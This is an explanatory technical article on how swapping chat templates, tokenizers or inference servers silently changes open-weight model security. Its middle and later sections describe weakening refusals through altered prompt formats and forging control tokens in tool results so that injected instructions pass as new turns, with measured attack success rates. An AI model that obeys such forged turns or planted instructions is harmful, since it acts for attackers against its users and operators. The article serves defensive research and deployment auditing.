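# How Swapping Tokenizers, Chat Templates or Inference Servers Changes a Language Model's Security

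## What turns a message into a model's answer, and which parts can be swapped?

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. The model takes in a sequence of whole numbers and outputs a score for every number that could come next. Other software turns a conversation into such a sequence and turns the resulting numbers back into an answer. Most of this software exists in several versions that accept the same inputs. An inference server, such as vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp or Ollama, loads the weights, runs them with this software and answers requests.

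Operators, the people or companies that run a model, usually change servers for practical reasons. According to *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025), vLLM is built for large cloud installations and llama.cpp for many kinds of personal devices. The benchmark *Bench360* (2025) found no server that was best in every setting. LMDeploy suited frequent cold starts, SGLang was best for batch work on mid-range graphics cards, and vLLM was best with many simultaneous users. A team whose traffic grows may therefore change servers but keep the model. The change can affect whether the model declines a harmful request or whether text from a web page can pass as an instruction, even if the team didn't consider either possibility.

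### From messages to numbers

In a short conversation with a weather assistant, for example, an application sends the server a system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions ("Answer briefly."), and a user message ("Weather in Paris?"). It also sends a description of a tool, in this case a function that looks up the weather. The model requests a call to the function, the application runs it, and the function returns "18 degrees, rain". The application adds this tool result to the list of messages and sends the whole list to the server again. Each message in the list has content and a role, such as system, user or tool.

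The weights cannot process a list of this kind. A chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, the numbered units of text it reads, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which runs the largest public hub for open models. Two parts produce that sequence. The chat template, a small program shipped with the model, turns the list of messages into a single text. It needs a template engine to run, such as Jinja2 in Python. The tokenizer then converts the text into tokens, and later converts the model's output back into text.

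Some tokens stand for words or pieces of words. Others are control tokens, reserved for marking structure, such as where a system message, user turn or tool result begins. The template writes markers into the text, and the tokenizer turns each marker into its control token. Even models trained from the same base can use different formats. In Hugging Face's example, one model trained from Mistral-7B puts instruction markers around the user's messages, while another labels every speaker by role. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

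The table follows the three messages in the format used by Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. Qwen's *Key Concepts* documents this format. The numbers from 151644 upwards are real control token IDs, taken from a listing in the forum thread *How to understand the special tokens?*. The smaller numbers are illustrative. The table leaves out the model's own request for the tool and the line breaks between turns.

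| Stage | System message | User message | Tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message list | role "system", content "Answer briefly." | role "user", content "Weather in Paris?" | role "tool", content "18 degrees, rain" |
| Rendered text | start-of-turn marker, "system", line break, "Answer briefly.", end-of-turn marker | start-of-turn marker, "user", line break, "Weather in Paris?", end-of-turn marker | start-of-turn marker, "user", line break, start-of-result marker, line break, "18 degrees, rain", line break, end-of-result marker, end-of-turn marker |
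| Token ids | 151644, 8948, 198, 16141, 26753, 13, 151645 | 151644, 872, 198, 28981, 304, 12095, 30, 151645 | 151644, 872, 198, 151665, 198, 16, 23, 12348, 11, 11174, 198, 151666, 151645 |

In the last column, the weather report is in a turn labeled "user", because Qwen treats tool results as "special user messages". Apart from the report's wording, only the numbers 151665 and 151666 distinguish it from something the user typed.

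Small details of the template and the tokenizer change the token sequence while the messages stay the same. A template normally ends by opening a turn for the assistant. Hugging Face notes that without this ending, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Some tokenizers add a start token, duplicating one that the template has already written. Mistral's *Tool Calling* shows one calculator exchange in several tokenizer versions, and a space follows many of the control markers in the older versions but not in the newest. Other details are deliberate settings. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) describes a setting that inserts an empty reasoning block, which makes the model skip its step-by-step reasoning.

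### From numbers to an answer

The server runs the token ids through the model's weights to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, then picks one token by sampling. A token *i* with score *z*ᵢ has probability exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. A lower temperature favours the likeliest tokens more strongly. For the reasoning mode of Qwen3-8B, Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6 and sampling from only the 20 likeliest tokens, narrowed to the smallest group whose combined probability reaches 0.95. Qwen also warns against greedy decoding, which always takes the top token. The server appends the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the model produces an end-of-turn token. Refusals are generated the same way, so anything that changes the scores or the sampling can in principle change how often a model refuses.

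Quantized versions of the weights use fewer bits to save memory, which changes the values slightly. Many quantized models are distributed as GGUF files, each of which holds the weights, the tokenizer data and the chat template together.

In the example, the final output might be the ids 2132, 374, 220, 16, 23, 12348, 323, 84253, 13, 151645, which the tokenizer turns back into "It is 18 degrees and raining." On the first trip through the server, the output was structured text that named the weather function and the city. A tool-call parser searches the output for such text and converts it into a request that the application can carry out, so the parser determines which parts of the model's output become actions.

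Parsers differ in the formats they accept. vLLM's *Tool Calling* describes some that expect a call in JSON, a common data format, others that expect a list in Python's notation, and one for the xLAM models that recognises several output styles. When the model can choose whether to call a tool, vLLM does not constrain its output and the parser tries to extract any calls from the text, so a call's arguments may be malformed.

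### Who supplies the parts

An operator rarely picks all of these parts one by one. Most arrive together with the model file or the server.

| Part | Some alternatives | Usual supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | the developer's original; an adapted copy from vLLM; the copy inside a GGUF file | model developer, server project or converter; the operator can substitute another |
| Template engine | Jinja2 in Python; the C++ engine in llama.cpp; Go's template engine in Ollama | server project |
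| Tokenizer | Hugging Face's tokenizer library; mistral-common, for Mistral's models | model developer for the vocabulary; library or server project for the code |
| Weights | full-precision release; 8-bit version; quantized GGUF file | model developer, or a converter who publishes through a model hub |
| Inference server, with its file loader | vLLM; SGLang; llama.cpp | server project |
| Sampling settings | the developer's defaults; greedy decoding; values in the request | model developer, operator or calling application |
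| Tool-call parser | the parsers of vLLM, SGLang or NVIDIA's Dynamo | server project; the operator selects one |

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, describe how developers typically release full-precision weights and community members convert them into the GGUF files that people deploy. By their count, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, in about 180,000 repositories and with 3,130 distinct chat templates. Someone unknown to both the developer and the operator may therefore have handled the template that runs on the operator's machine.

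A single product can also offer alternatives. Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for serving models, prepares prompts with its own Rust code, but the operator can switch to vLLM's Python code. The reasons for switching listed in NVIDIA's *vLLM Chat Processor* include a chat template that the Rust code "doesn't handle correctly". A single start-up option determines which program builds the prompt, while the weights and the request stay the same. Servers can also use different names for the same parser. According to NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)*, Dynamo's "hermes" parser is called "qwen25" in SGLang when it serves Qwen models.

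### Security properties and silent changes

A security property is a statement about what a system will not do or allow, even on hostile input. Unlike an ordinary requirement, such as that the assistant answers questions about the weather, it cannot be established with a few examples. For instance, no number of examples can show that text in a tool result never produces a control token, because the claim covers every text an attacker might write.

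Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) express this property mathematically in *Nameless Tokenization*. Let *C* be the set of control tokens that a template uses and *E* the encoder, the half of the tokenizer that turns text into tokens. The property holds when *E*(*t*) ∩ *C* = ∅ for every text *t* that an attacker can choose, meaning that no such text produces a control token. A standard tokenizer lacks this property because it encodes the template's markers and the content of messages with the same function, so an attacker can produce a control token by entering its written form.

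A silent change happens when a swap adds or removes a security property without raising an error or visibly affecting ordinary use. The definition includes gains because an operator who doesn't know that one swap added a protection will not notice when the next swap removes it.

Ordinary functional tests are poorly suited to finding silent changes. Two components that give identical outputs on a set of everyday inputs may still differ on other inputs, and the security property mostly concerns those other inputs. Yang and colleagues built an encoder that had the standard vocabulary but could not turn a string into a control token. On attack-free prompts from three standard language tasks, and across five families of tokenizer, it produced exactly the same tokens as the standard encoder. They then generated 16,415 variations on the text of control markers. The standard encoder let a control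 token through in 27.3 percent of them and the modified encoder in none. The variations were made to resemble markers, so 27.3 percent is not an estimate of how often this happens in real traffic, but one successful variation is enough to break the security property.

The difference may not show up in logs either. The text of a marker can reach the model as one control token or as several ordinary tokens, and Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that the request, the served text and the audit log look identical in both cases. An operator would have to inspect the token ids to tell them apart. With request logging on, vLLM records those ids only at its most detailed level, DEBUG. At the INFO level, it records the request's identifier and parameters.

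On OpenAI's interface, a field called "strict" guarantees that the arguments of a tool call match the format the application has declared. vLLM accepts the field so that existing applications keep working, but the field has no effect on what the model generates. An application might rely on the guarantee to confine a file-deleting tool to three permitted folders. After a move to vLLM, its requests would still succeed and typical calls would look the same, but the server would no longer enforce the list of folders. vLLM documents this, but an operator who has not read that page would get no warning at run time.

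Other incompatibilities cause an immediate error. For example, one of Mistral's templates raises an error unless every tool call has an ID of exactly nine digits, and vLLM generates longer ones. The operator discovers the problem at the first attempt, and vLLM supplies adapted templates that fix it. A conformance test, which checks an implementation against a specification or a reference implementation, could in principle make changes that raise no error just as visible. The test would have to include hostile inputs, and somebody would first have to write down which property those inputs should test.

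### Four kinds of property

Most people associate a safe model with refusing harmful requests. The usual measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. No model declines all of them, so refusal has to be measured as a rate on a stated set of requests, and a swap matters if it changes that rate by more than chance would explain. Fogel and colleagues cite earlier work, known as ChatBug, in which models complied with requests they would otherwise refuse when the format in use differed from the format in training. Such a mismatch is easy to produce by accident. According to Ollama's *Template*, a model imported into Ollama without a template receives the user's text verbatim, with no markers.

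Separating instructions from data means that the model uses text such as the weather report in the example without obeying any instructions in it. A prompt injection attack tries to break this separation by placing instructions in such text. Researchers measure these attacks by the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack achieves its stated goal. An attacker can, for example, forge control tokens or just use persuasive wording.

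The safety of the host machine depends little on how the model behaves. A chat template is a program and a model file is a complicated input, so an insecure template engine or file loader can give the file's author access to the machine. For example, llama-cpp-python ran chat templates without a sandbox, which let them execute code on the host.

The remaining kind is the integrity of the shipped files. It holds when a server loads the files the developer released, or conversions that changed only what they were supposed to change. Fogel and colleagues found that chat templates largely lack guarantees of origin, and that users treat high download numbers as an informal sign of safety.

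Any of the four can fail by accident or through tampering, and the two causes call for different checks. Accidental differences can appear wherever two programs diverge, so testing a wide range of odd inputs has a fair chance of finding them. A tamperer chooses the input that triggers the harmful behaviour and can pick one that no tester would think of. The templates altered by Fogel and colleagues behave like the original until a particular phrase appears in a message. Comparing the template with the developer's own copy would expose the change, but it doesn't help when two servers that haven't been tampered with produce different prompts from the same template.

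## Why do two servers build different prompts for the same model?

Model developers usually write chat templates in Jinja, a small programming language for generating text. A template writes out the messages and their markers, and it can contain conditions, for example to add tool descriptions only if the request includes tools. Servers that run on Python can run the template with Jinja2, the standard Python implementation. Servers in other programming languages need their own implementation of Jinja or another way to build the prompt, so the same template can produce different text or an error there.

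### Jinja in C++

The developers of llama.cpp, a C++ program, adopted a library called minja, which the desktop applications Jan and GPT4All also use. As its developer ochafik explains in *minja.hpp*, the library is deliberately small, at about 2,500 lines, and is not meant to be fully compatible with Jinja. It supports what the templates of major models need, but lacks most of Jinja's filters (small functions that transform a value) and several kinds of statement.

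A missing feature tends to stop the template with an error, so the operator finds out. Other differences can change the prompt without raising an error. In Jinja, a variable that nobody supplied is "undefined", while one supplied with an empty value is "none". minja treats the two as the same. Suppose a template adds a default safety instruction only when the application has supplied no system text. Under Jinja2, an application that sends nothing gets the instruction, while one that deliberately sends an empty value does not. minja handles both cases the same way, so one of these applications must receive a different prompt than it would under Jinja2.

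minja also adjusts the messages before the template runs. Some templates expect the arguments of a tool call as text and others expect a structured object, and minja converts them to suit the template. Its tests are thorough within their range. For each model on a list, the test program runs the template in Python's Jinja2 on sample conversations, stores the results and requires minja to reproduce them exactly. The tests do not cover a new model whose template uses a feature that no listed template needed.

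llama.cpp's developers later wrote an engine of their own, which has separate values for "none" and "undefined" and, according to llama.cpp's documentation, can keep track of which text came from the user. The tracking has a side effect. Some templates put a space before the user's message so that the tokenizer can merge the space and the first word into one token. The new engine keeps the template's text apart from the user's, so the space becomes a token by itself. The characters are the same as in Python, but the model reads different numbers.

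The new engine also had gaps. In February 2026, loci-dev's *jinja : add missing 'in' test to template engine* reported that it lacked a test for whether a value belongs to a list. Templates that used the test failed with an error, which broke tool calls for Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's model for programming. Another template used a "call block", a statement that minja supports. LaRose's *server : move chat-template thinking probe inside the init try/catch* reported that the template loaded, but llama.cpp's command-line program crashed when applying it.

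Changes in how the engine treats ordinary values are harder to notice. In one release, llama.cpp began to treat an undefined value as an empty string or list when a template passes it to certain filters. Another update, *jinja : support ensure_ascii=true, string repetition and int/float self-filtering*, added an option that one model's template needed for writing tool descriptions. The option makes accented letters appear in the prompt as numeric codes instead of the letters themselves. Two versions of the same server can therefore give the model different tokens for the same tool description.

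### Go templates and hand-written renderers

Ollama uses templates written in Go's template language instead of running the model's Jinja template. Someone therefore has to rewrite each Jinja template for Ollama, and anything the new version leaves out never reaches the model. An Ollama template has placeholders for the system message, the user's prompt, the list of messages and the available tools. According to Ollama's documentation, a model gains tool support when someone adds the tools placeholder to its template.

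For some models, Ollama builds the prompt with ordinary Go code, called a renderer, instead of a template. The first renderer was for Qwen3-Coder, whose format would have been hard to follow in a template, according to the developer's notes on the change. The model's package has to name the renderer because Ollama cannot infer it from the architecture recorded with the weights. Qwen3-Coder shares that architecture with other Qwen3 models that use a different format. A package that does not name the renderer has to rely on a template, even if it contains the same weights.

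The developer compared the renderer's output with the reference implementation's, then wrote tests that specify the expected text of several conversations. One test uses a weather tool with only one parameter, the temperature unit. According to a comment in the code, a second parameter, the location, can't be added until Ollama can keep parameters in a predictable order. So at that time, even two identical requests to the same server could have produced prompts that listed a tool's parameters in different orders.

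### How Gemma 4 lost most of its template

Hugging Face lets Ollama users download GGUF files straight from its hub, so it has to supply a Go template for files that contain a Jinja one. By default, it selects one from a list of common templates, based on the template inside the GGUF file. It also publishes a program, *@huggingface/ollama-utils*, that translates Jinja templates into Go templates. According to the program's documentation, most templates convert automatically, but some results may be wrong. A developer has to write a special handler for templates that rewrite earlier messages, such as DeepSeek's, which deletes the model's reasoning from previous turns.

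In a 2026 thread on Hugging Face's forum, *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user reported that many models behaved oddly in Ollama. The user investigated a quantized copy of Gemma 4, one of Google's open models. The model's page on Hugging Face displayed a long, complex template, but Ollama showed only a few lines. The user then queried the registry from which Ollama had downloaded the model and found that it supplied the template as a separate 159-byte file, alongside the 9.7-gigabyte GGUF file that held the model. The GGUF file still contained the full template, but Ollama used the short one.

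The short template has places for a system message, a user's prompt and the model's response, but none for tool descriptions, tool results, images or the reasoning setting. In the weather example, it could include the question about Paris but not the description of the weather function or the report of rain. It also writes the start-of-text token only when there is a system message, although the tokenizer may add that token anyway.

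An application that needs tools might detect that they are missing, because Ollama has traditionally inferred from the template whether a model supports them. A short conversation without tools gives no sign of this, because the turn markers are correct for Gemma 4 and the model answers normally.

The user found the problem in files from several converters. Ollama's own release of Gemma 4 did not have it, because that release uses a renderer for the model family. Commenters in the thread blame Hugging Face's selection or conversion step rather than the people who made the GGUF files. The template inside the file is intact, which supports this explanation, but the exact cause is still a guess.

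Running the original Jinja template does not guarantee the same prompt either, because Google's developers revised it several times after release. For example, the corrections lucianommartins proposed in *fix* make the template write empty values as "null" instead of Python's "None" and, by default, keep the model's earlier reasoning in the prompt through a series of tool calls. They also make the template raise an error when an application supplies a tool call's arguments as plain text, instead of silently producing a malformed prompt.

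Copies of a template don't change when the original is updated. One supplier of GGUF files added an official template update on 24 July 2026, according to a commit history that Palo Alto Networks reproduces. Anyone who had already downloaded a GGUF file kept the old template inside it until they downloaded the file again. Separate template files can also fall behind. In *Sync chat_template.jinja with upstream*, bmbrowning asked for a derived model's template to be updated to match Google's, then closed the request because someone had already made the same request.

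vLLM adds another variant. Its guide to Gemma 4 recommends a template adapted to vLLM's own parsers. A user of version 0.20.0 reported in *What is the correct chat template when serving gemma4?* that the model's reasoning disappeared during tool calls with this template and returned without it. The operator in this case had followed the server project's instructions.

### Fallbacks and changed defaults

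A server may also substitute another template when it cannot use the model's own. With Jinja switched off, llama.cpp's server supported only certain templates. For the rest, it fell back to ChatML, a popular format with the same turn markers as Qwen's. The code change *Fix chatml fallback for unsupported builtin templates (when --jinja not enabled)* shows that the server logged a warning that responses might be "suboptimal", but the application that sent the request received an ordinary answer. The warning did not mention refusals, so an operator who read it would have had little reason to test them.

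In December 2025, llama.cpp's developers changed the server's default setting for Jinja. The change caused problems in RamaLama, a tool that uses llama.cpp to serve models in containers. In February 2026, Eaves reported in *Restores previous llama.cpp jinja behavior* that some models no longer worked with RamaLama's new base images. One was SmolVLM-500M, a small model that accepts images. Its template loops over the parts of a message, such as text and a picture. But the message arrived as a single piece of text, so the loop failed and the server exited while loading the model.

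Eaves's fix, merged on 13 February, turns Jinja off for models that accept images and leaves it on for the others, so one RamaLama installation builds prompts in two ways, depending on the model. The SmolVLM failure was obvious, and the project fixed it quickly. Models whose templates run without an error under both settings are more worrying, because an upgrade could have changed their prompts without any message to operators who had relied on llama.cpp's default.

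### Effects on refusals

The reports about Gemma 4, RamaLama and vLLM describe real differences between ways of serving a model, but they do not include refusal tests. Researchers have measured refusals in experiments that imitate a swap by keeping the weights and changing the prompt's format or one of the template's settings, without moving the model to another server.

*ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment of this kind, treated the format as something an attacker could manipulate. A user who controls the whole prompt can leave out the markers or use those of another model. The researchers sent 520 harmful instructions to several chat models, both in each model's own format and in altered formats. The table gives the percentage of answers that a separate moderation model judged harmful.

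| Model | Own format | No markers | ChatML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7 | 40.4 | 37.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9 | 55.6 | 9.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 12.7 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.2 |

The researchers also used a measure that counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful. By that measure, removing the markers raised the share of harmful answers from 1.1 to 65.4 percent for Llama 3 and from 5.6 to 90.6 percent for Vicuna. But this measure also counts irrelevant or garbled answers as harmful, and a model may produce more of those without its usual format. The moderation model's figures are therefore more reliable, and they still show a large increase for all four models.

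An operator can create both altered formats without an attacker. A chat model imported into Ollama without a template receives nearly the same prompt as in the "no markers" column, and llama.cpp used ChatML as its fallback. The ChatML results vary too much between models to support a general rule. Llama 3 hardly changed, Vicuna became about ten times as likely to give a harmful answer, and Mistral gave fewer harmful answers than in its own format. These models are from 2023 and 2024, so the numbers are weak evidence about current ones.

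A later study, *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026), removed the parts of the format separately. It tested three small models on 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection, each in five versions. One version left out the tokens that mark the start of the text and the ends of turns, and another left out the markers that identify the user and the assistant. The study also tested a plain-text format with the headings "Instruction" and "Response", and the bare request. The table gives the attack success rate in percent for the original models.

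| Model | Full format | No start or end tokens | No role markers | Plain-text headings | Bare request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2 | 16.4 | 22.3 | 35.4 | 35.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.7 | 32.4 | 48.8 | 33.9 | 32.1 |

Every change raised the compliance rate in all three models, but removing more of the format did not always raise it further. Qwen complied with almost half of the requests after losing only its role markers, compared with about a third after losing the entire format. A nearly correct template can therefore weaken refusals more than having no template. The smallest differences, such as Gemma's rise from 11.6 to 14.5 percent, should be treated with caution because the five versions of a request are not independent tests. The plain-text format also raised compliance on a second set of requests, SORRY-Bench, from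 26.7 to 35.2 percent for Llama, from 16.0 to 19.9 percent for Gemma and from 36.3 to 44.9 percent for Qwen.

The study mainly examined knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the output probabilities of a larger one. Budathoki and colleagues distilled the three small models on harmless instructions. When the training data included the chat template, the distilled models complied with more harmful requests than the originals, although nothing in the data encouraged this. The researchers then removed the same parts of the format, but no single part explained the increase across all three models.

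Distillation also changed how a model reacted to a damaged format. The distilled Llama complied with 39.8 percent of the HarmBench requests in the full format but only 25.8 percent without the start and end tokens. In the original Llama, removing those tokens had raised the rate. So an operator who tests a new template engine on a developer's original release can't assume that a fine-tuned version will respond the same way.

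Budathoki and colleagues suggest that models learn to refuse partly in response to the role markers and the change of turn from user to assistant. If so, a model has fewer cues to refuse when the markers are missing, and further training on the same markers could weaken their association with refusal. This hypothesis does not explain why Mistral gave fewer harmful answers in the ChatML format.

A template setting, such as Qwen3's reasoning switch, can also affect refusals even when the template's markers are intact. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to four sizes of Qwen3 with the switch off and on. Each model had the same weights in both modes, and another AI model judged the answers.

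| Qwen3 size | Unsafe answers, reasoning off (%) | Unsafe answers, reasoning on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 |
| 1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 |
| 4B | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| 8B | 18.3 | 20.0 |

Compliance was 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points higher with reasoning on. In Latif and colleagues' paired test, which compares the two answers to each request, the difference was significant for the three smaller models but not for the 8B model (p = 0.0535). Compliance was also higher at all four sizes when SORRY-Bench's own judging model scored the answers, so the direction does not depend on a single judge. But each request got only one answer per mode, and the researchers ran the two larger models in 4-bit quantized form.

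The increase was larger when Latif and colleagues also counted harmful material in the visible reasoning, ranging from 5.2 to 13.4 points, and it was significant at every size. Some of these responses give harmful help in the reasoning and then end in a refusal. That help reaches the user unless the server or the application removes the reasoning from the output.

This experiment is the closest of the three to what operators do every day. According to llama.cpp's *server : support jinja extra template kwargs*, the operator can set Qwen3's reasoning switch when starting the server, or the application can send it with a request. If the application turns reasoning off but its requests go to a server with a generic template that lacks the switch, the model may reason anyway. For Qwen3-1.7B, that would be the difference between 31.7 and 40.8 percent unsafe answers in the test by Latif and colleagues.

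## Can text from a user or a tool pass as a control token?

Two servers can build the same prompt text and still give the model different tokens. In the weather example, suppose the weather service's report contains the written form of Qwen's end-of-turn marker. One server's tokenizer may convert those characters into 151645, the number that the template itself uses to end a turn, while another's may split them into several ordinary tokens. On the first server, the tool result seems to end in the middle of the report, and the model may read the text after that point as a new turn from the user or the operator.

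### How a marker becomes a control token

A tokenizer's main vocabulary consists of subwords, the words and fragments of words into which it splits ordinary text. Control tokens are usually in a separate table of added tokens. Yang and colleagues explain that common tokenizers search the text for entries in this table before splitting anything. The tokenizer replaces each match with that entry's number and splits only the remaining text into subwords.

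The chat template writes its control markers as text and relies on the tokenizer to convert them into control tokens. It inserts the content of messages into the same text, so nothing in the finished prompt distinguishes a marker the template wrote from one that came from a web page. Developers of open-weight models publish their templates, so an attacker can look up how the markers are spelled.

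The safe condition stated earlier, that *E*(*t*) never contains a member of *C* when *t* is untrusted text, therefore fails when *t* is simply the spelling of a control token.

In August 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared this behaviour to SQL injection. A website open to that attack pastes a visitor's text into a database command, so the visitor can type the character that ends the text and then add their own commands. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relayed the comparison and pointed to a remedy, the split_special_tokens setting in Hugging Face's transformers library. The setting, available since August 2023, encodes the spelling of a control token as ordinary text. With the tokenizer of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, the assistant marker becomes the single number 32001 by default and six ordinary tokens with the setting on. Willison thought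 that the library's function for applying chat templates "should correctly handle this", but asked for confirmation. The audit by Yang and colleagues suggests that it usually doesn't, since 99.6 percent of the tokenizers they tested produced a control token from message text through that function.

Mistral's first tokenizer encoded the markers around an instruction as ordinary text, so a user could type them. Mistral designed its later tokenizers to prevent this. They use control tokens that, according to Mistral AI's *Control Tokens*, exist only as numbers and have no text form that the tokenizer would recognise. The tokenizer encodes each message separately and inserts the control tokens between them. vLLM can build prompts this way by passing the messages to Mistral's library, mistral-common, which returns token ids.

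However, the same models can also run with a standard tokenizer, as Yang and colleagues did with Ministral-3-8B, one of Mistral's open models. When the system message only stated the task, a forged turn in the user's message succeeded in 100 percent of cases for one injected instruction and in 66.2 percent for another. If mistral-common works as documented, an operator who switches from it to the standard tokenizer silently loses its protection, because the weights and ordinary answers stay the same.

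### Two audits of published tokenizers

Yang and colleagues started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub and audited the 256 that had a chat template, a control token and a tokenizer that loaded without running code from the model's repository. They rendered test conversations to find out which control tokens each template uses. Then they put the spelling of each token into user messages on its own, in a sentence, repeated, between line breaks and in several Unicode forms.

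All 256 tokenizers converted text from at least one user or tool message into a control token. With `split_special_tokens` on, 56.6 percent of them still did. The result depends strongly on the model family.

| Model family | Tokenizers | Still forgeable with the setting on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 84.7 |
| NVIDIA | 11 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72.2 |
| IBM | 6 | 50.0 |
| AllenAI | 4 | 25.0 |
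| Microsoft | 10 | 20.0 |
| Meta | 8 | 0.0 |
| Google | 5 | 0.0 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 0.0 |
| Other | 132 | 50.8 |
| All | 256 | 56.6 |

The setting misses so many tokens because split_special_tokens affects only entries in the added-token table whose "special" field is true. Developers normally set this field to true for turn markers, but often leave it false for the markers around tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning. Six of the eight control tokens that Qwen3.8-27B uses are not special. A likely reason is that servers can remove special tokens from the model's output, and a tool-call parser needs to find the tool markers there. If so, a choice made to help parse output also makes it possible for text in tool results, through which agents read web pages and emails, to pass as control tokens.

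The setting's effect on the 16,415 marker variations mentioned earlier also varied by model. It lowered the share that produced a control token from 27.3 to 5.1 percent overall, but only to 18.3 percent for Qwen3.8-27B.

Zhan and colleagues found the same gap with a different count. They examined the 400 most downloaded chat models whose tokenizers load without custom code and grouped those that behave identically, leaving 67 configurations. In 33 of these, covering 255 models, the setting leaves between 1 and 19 tool or reasoning markers intact. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 13 such markers, GLM-4.5 has 10, Qwen3 has 6, and Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss have none. Zhan and colleagues counted a marker only if writing it in a message added a token that the prompt would otherwise have lacked. This count is conservative because an attacker can also benefit from repeating a marker that the template already uses.

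An operator who copies a server configuration from a Llama 3.1 deployment to a Qwen3 deployment would therefore keep the setting but lose part of its effect. No error appears when the setting leaves a marker intact. The setting is also easy to misapply. If a server applies it to the finished prompt, the template's own markers are split along with the attacker's. The server therefore has to encode the messages separately from the template's text.

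### The same text with different token ids

The audits show that forgery is possible, but not how much it helps an attacker. A forged marker looks like a turn boundary, and the model normally also receives it as the token that marked turn boundaries in training. Zhan and colleagues separated these two advantages by keeping every byte of the prompt the same and changing only the token ids.

They used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the model reads a tool result that contains an attacker's instruction. An attack succeeded if the model then called the tool that the attacker had named. The injected text imitated a new system turn, and the researchers prepared it in four versions:

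- Reserved: the markers become control tokens. The researchers confirmed for six markers that vLLM 0.11.0 does this by default with text in user messages and tool results.
- Split: the markers become ordinary subwords.
- Matched: the markers become control tokens, and the researchers cut ordinary words in the tool result into smaller pieces until the prompt has as many tokens as in Split.
- Plaintext: the instruction has role labels in plain words instead of markers.

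The matched version is needed because splitting the markers adds 7 to 33 tokens, and splitting text into unusual tokens can itself affect a model. The value of the control tokens to the attacker is then Δ = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split), where ASR is the attack success rate. The researchers ran 400 of the benchmark's harmful-action cases and 400 of its data-theft cases three to five times per model. All figures except the gap are success rates in percent.

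| Model | Attack | Reserved | Matched | Split | Plaintext | Gap Δ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | harmful action | 84.8 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | data theft | 90.9 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 41.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | harmful action | 98.2 | 97.8 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | data theft | 99.5 | 99.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | harmful action | 71.5 | 71.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
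| GLM-4.5 | data theft | 92.3 | 92.7 | 27.2 | 8.0 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | harmful action | 85.0 | 84.8 | 26.2 | 31.1 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | data theft | 76.9 | 78.6 | 39.3 | 57.8 | 39.3 |

The extra tokens made almost no difference, since Matched stayed within 1.7 points of Reserved throughout. The control tokens made a 39 to 66 point difference for Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS. For Llama and Seed-OSS, the split markers did worse than plain role labels. All eight gaps except the one for data theft on Qwen3-8B were significant in every run.

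The researchers repeated the test for harmful actions on 200 cases, using Hugging Face's transformers library instead of vLLM. Llama's gap was 55.0 points with transformers and 55.2 with vLLM, so the effect comes from the weights and token ids rather than the server. The gap also remained when the researchers moved the extra tokens next to the markers.

Qwen3-8B recognised the forged turn mostly from its text. Capitalising the first letter of each split marker lowered the attack's success rate by 39 points. The model also seems to need reasoning to connect the split markers with the control tokens they spell out. With reasoning off, the split version's success rate for harmful actions fell from 75.3 to 35.8 percent, while the control-token version worked slightly better than before. The gap between the two grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points. Qwen3's reasoning switch is a template setting, so a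 template that handles it differently can change how much a tokenizer defence helps.

Further experiments suggest that models learn during instruction tuning to respond to a control token's input vector, the list of numbers that represents the token. When Zhan and colleagues replaced the vectors of the forged markers with that of a different control token, the attack still succeeded in 86.9 percent of cases on Qwen3-8B and 96.1 percent on Llama. Replacing them with the average of the marker's subword vectors lowered the success rate on Llama to 58.4 percent. The researchers also measured how much the control tokens raised the score of the attacker's tool over the user's in three tuned models and their base versions. The control tokens had a clear advantage in all three tuned models but in none of the base models. During tuning, control tokens appear only at real turn boundaries, so a model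 can learn to treat their vectors as a reliable sign that a new turn has begun.

The gaps were smaller on AgentDojo, a benchmark of complete tasks with several tool calls, which counts an attack as successful only if it achieves the attacker's goal. Across 409 pairs of a user task and an attack, the control tokens raised attack success by 10.3 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B. A second test, on 224 pairs, included Llama and Seed-OSS. The gap was positive in all ten combinations of model and task area, and significant in every run in six of them. On Llama's banking tasks, splitting the markers reduced attack success from 22.5 to 6.7 percent. Attacks on AgentDojo succeed less often to begin with, which limits how large the gap can be.

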